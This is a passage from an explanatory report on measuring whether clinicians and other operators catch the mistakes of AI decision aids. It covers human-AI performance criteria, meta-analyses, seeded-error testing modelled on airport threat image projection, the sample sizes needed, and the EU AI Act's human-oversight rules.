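The biggest gap in the first row is that researchers often do not report how a measure affects people's response to correct advice. Without that figure, a hospital cannot tell whether a measure that worked when half of the advice was wrong would help with an aid that is wrong in one case out of 50. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether doctors learn to type any first answer just to get past the prompt, or get used to a traffic light.

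Most tests of forcing concern a single decision. *AI Watchdog* found no test of it as a defence against manipulation over a long chatbot conversation, where the user's "own answer" may already reflect what the chatbot told them. There is also little evidence on combining measures. An operator who must answer first, read an explanation and interpret a confidence rating may have less attention left for the patient than one who does only one of these.

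Fewer accepted errors may not mean less harm, either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful language model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians let 67 of these into the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that its reviewers attributed to the system. The accepted errors may have been too few to affect the average, or the system's good advice may have offset them. A hospital could not determine which explanation is right from a trial that counts only accepted errors.

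## Testing whether the supervision works

A hospital that has chosen its measures still has to find out whether its staff catch the aid's mistakes. Asking them is not enough, because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 study by the AI nonprofit METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. The hospital needs to score the staff with the aid, the staff without it, and the aid alone on comparable cases.

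### Two criteria

One criterion is that the operator and the AI together make more accurate decisions than the AI alone. If they don't, the operator's checking isn't improving accuracy. The other is that they are at least as accurate as the operator alone, so that adding the AI hasn't made the decisions worse.

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%, better than either alone.

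Which criterion a human-AI pair meets can also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose operators correct 60% of the AI's wrong answers, wrongly override 4% of its right ones, and would make 200 errors in 1,000 cases on their own.

| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Errors by operators with the AI | Errors by operators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 220 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 76 | 200 |
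| 5% | 50 | 58 | 200 |
| 1% | 10 | 44 | 200 |

With the worst aid, these operators do better than the AI but worse than they would alone. With the two best aids, they do better than they would alone but worse than the AI. They beat the AI only if it is wrong in more than about 6% of cases, so a test in which half of the advice is wrong would make them look far too good on the first criterion, beating the AI.

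The first criterion matters most where the organisation could let the AI decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the human-AI pair with people alone can be enough where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Even then, a pair that performs worse than the AI alone is not using some of the AI's good advice.

Showing that the aid is "no worse" also requires a margin, the largest loss of accuracy the hospital would tolerate. Suppose a small trial estimates that the aid raises accuracy by one percentage point, with a confidence interval from a loss of four points to a gain of six. The difference is not statistically significant, but the results are still compatible with a loss of four points. The hospital should set the margin beforehand and accept the aid only if the interval excludes any loss larger than the margin.

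### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 analysis combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Both analyses express differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that one group's average score was half a standard deviation above the other's.

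| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The pairs usually met the second criterion, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The 2024 analysis is directly relevant to decision support because in over 95% of its systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI alone did better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

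Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone is slightly biased against the pair. If the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with a score that luck has raised. This would make small losses look larger, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

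The newer analysis has its own weaknesses. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and the second AI, which audited the first one's work, may make the same mistakes. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the AI alone, so most of this research cannot be used to check whether the first criterion was met. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over unaided people in the 2026 one, a result its researchers call exploratory. The experiments in both analyses varied so much that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital.

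### A test procedure

The test should start with a list of the failures that the operator is supposed to catch. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes drawing a diagram of the work and marking every point where information passes between person and machine. At each point, the analyst considers what could go wrong with the output and how the person could misuse or ignore it.

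The example is an invented system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The recommendation might change too often, or controllers might be unable to understand it in time. A controller who cannot follow it may ignore the system from then on or accept the recommendation anyway, so a test that looked only for overreliance would miss the controllers who ignore the system. Nobody has shown that such a diagram identifies every important failure, so a hospital should add the failures recorded in its own incident reports.

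Next, operators work through cases on which the AI does well, moderately well and badly. The Ohio State researchers who tested nurses with a risk percentage call this Joint Activity Testing, and they analyse the three kinds of case separately. Ohio State University says that most of their projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. Half of the operators can see a case with advice and the other half without, swapping for the next case. This gives every case an unaided comparison without anyone seeing the same case twice.

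Some test cases should contain a problem that the aid does not flag, with the screen looking the same as when nothing is wrong. In others, the aid should disappear or report that it has no data. These two kinds of failure need separate scores because people respond to them differently. In a longer test, the aid should also get worse partway through.

The testers then record how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The hospital can use both rates to recalculate the result for the error rate it expects in practice, as in the table above. This assumes that operators would behave the same with a more accurate aid, but they may well become less watchful. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also recommend tracking the time staff spend on verification and the outputs that nobody has dealt with.

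For faults that persist, testers need to measure the detection delay, and they can do so exactly, since they know when they introduced the fault. The calculation must include operators who never notice. If eight of 20 operators report a fault after six minutes on average and the other 12 don't report it during the hour-long test, the median delay is more than an hour, so reporting a six-minute delay would be misleading.

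The hospital should repeat these tests with new cases after some months of use, because habits and skills change. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't establish long-term effects on learning or skill. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to their first analysis, calls for experiments that give people a chance to learn and that test how they learn. Operators who get feedback might improve with time, so a single early test could be too pessimistic. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose testing again after any change to the workflow, and checking the model's own accuracy after a change of version or data.

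This is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, as its advocates admit in AI Frontiers. They are writing software and a guide to make simpler versions possible. They also warn against assuming that a system is safe once each failure found in testing has been patched, since a patch can introduce new failures.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the organisation inserts to see whether the operator catches it, such as the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Seeded errors let testing continue during normal work.

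Airports have done something similar for years. Almost none of the bags that screeners X-ray contain a weapon, so their employer would otherwise have little idea how many weapons they miss. Threat image projection adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

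One objection is that people learn to spot the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for their choice of images, they found that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners also often complained of unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In all, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems, which were much more common when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a piece of baggage (8%).

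If screeners caught all the unrealistic images, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. That is the lowest figure consistent with the data, so the flaws could have inflated the hit rate by up to six points. The true effect is probably smaller, because the raters had an hour's introduction to the flaws and could display a frame around the weapon, whereas a screener at work has to work through a queue. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but that airports should reduce the flaws.

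The other objection is that frequent fakes change vigilance. Airports partly intend this, because screeners tend to miss rare threats, but the hit rate they measure is then that of screeners who regularly see weapons. Suppose a decision aid is wrong in 1 case in 1,000 and the hospital seeds an error in 1 case in 100. The operator now meets an error about every 90 cases, and ten out of 11 are fakes. If the hospital stops seeding after a successful trial, it cannot assume that operators will keep catching errors at the same rate. It could keep seeding permanently, as airports do, or reduce the seeding rate in stages and watch whether operators start to miss more errors.

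Operators may also come to treat every error as a test and respond to a real one without urgency. It would help to base the test errors on ones the aid has made, and to require the same response to test errors and real ones.

Seeding needs more care in a clinic than at an airport, where missing a fake threat harms nobody. If a doctor accepts a seeded wrong diagnosis, the software has to reveal it as soon as the doctor records the decision, before anyone acts on it. Where that isn't possible, old cases with known outcomes can be added to the queue instead. This works for scans but not on a ward, where the nurse would expect to find the patient in a bed.

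A high catch rate can also be meaningless by itself, because a screener who reported every bag would catch every fake. If managers punish only misses, operators will learn to reject more good advice, so the hospital has to count those rejections in the same period.

### How many errors to seed

A hospital can claim with 95% confidence that its operators catch at least 90% of errors if they catch all 29 errors in a test with 29 seeded errors. Operators who catch exactly 90% of errors would do this with a probability of 0.9 to the 29th power, or 0.047, which is below 5%. With 28 seeded errors, the probability of catching them all is 0.052, so a perfect score is not quite enough.

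If operators miss one of the 29 seeded errors, the test supports with only 80% confidence the claim that they catch at least 90%, because operators who catch exactly 90% would do at least that well about 20% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result shows only that they catch at least about 85%. To allow for one miss and still show 90% at 95% confidence, the hospital needs 46 seeded errors.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing if operators really catch 95% |
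|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% |

The smallest test is a poor choice because operators who comfortably exceed the standard would fail it more than three times out of four, as the last column shows. The hospital must also choose the size of the test in advance. If it starts with 29, sees one miss and carries on to 46, the chance of passing operators who catch only 90% rises from about 5% to about 7%.

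All of this assumes that the errors are independent and of the same kind. Testing staff with 29 wrong drug doses doesn't show whether they would catch missed fractures, so testing four kinds of failure takes at least 116 seeded errors. Showing all 29 errors of one kind to one nurse tests only that nurse, while spreading them over ten nurses tests the group, whose average might combine some who catch everything with others who catch 80%. At one seeded error per 100 cases, 29 errors take 2,900 cases. An aid that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would take about 29,000 cases to make 29 errors by itself, and the hospital would still have to identify them.

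### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education and employment. The rules distinguish the provider, which supplies the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

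- understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters, given how little a second person helped Skitka's students.

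Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In practice, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* gives the limits as 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, ten if it may have caused a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the duty passes to the deployer if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. These limits run from awareness, so they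 do not shorten the time it takes to detect a failure or ensure that undetected failures are reported.

In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. For the uses that the Act lists, such as those in employment and education, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

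The Commission issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's summer 2026 draft guidelines cover transparency and which systems count as high-risk. Article 14 itself sets no catch rate and prescribes no test.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the list in Article 14 into questions for companies that use language models to assess job applicants. The questions cover which design choices reduce automation bias, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers can correct a ranking outside predefined exceptions. A company could have good answers to all of these and still not know how many bad rankings its recruiters accept.

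### Presence without proof

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act assumes people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, though studies have found that they do it poorly. In AI Frontiers, the Ohio State researchers say that Article 14 calls for oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The paper treats this as a failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. Because the figure covers only errors made with AI, it does not show that the clinicians would have done better without it.

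The EU's AI Act requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company might comply by putting a person somewhere in the process. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it is hard to call a reviewer who approves everything effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a research seminar on oversight, likewise lists ways to evaluate effectiveness among the requirements for effective oversight.

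The reply is right about the wording, but most of the detailed requirements concern what overseers are able to do. In the experiments, many people could have overridden the system and didn't, including Volvo test drivers who could have braked. Requiring awareness of automation bias is particularly weak, given how little warnings have helped. Whether a provider has to show that overseers catch errors will therefore depend on how authorities and courts interpret "effectively".

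*Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness without an agreed measure of "safe enough". Requiring the same catch rate for every system would make little sense, because missing a tumour and misranking a job applicant do different amounts of harm. It would also tempt providers to seed errors that are easy to catch. An authority could instead require each provider to set its own target, justify it by the harm involved, and report how often supervisors catch realistic errors and how often they wrongly reject the system's advice.

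*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that if anything determines whether the human fallback works in practice before the requirements apply, it will be contracts. A hospital that buys a decision aid in 2026 can already ask the supplier for results from tests with clinicians and make payment depend on repeating them on its own wards.
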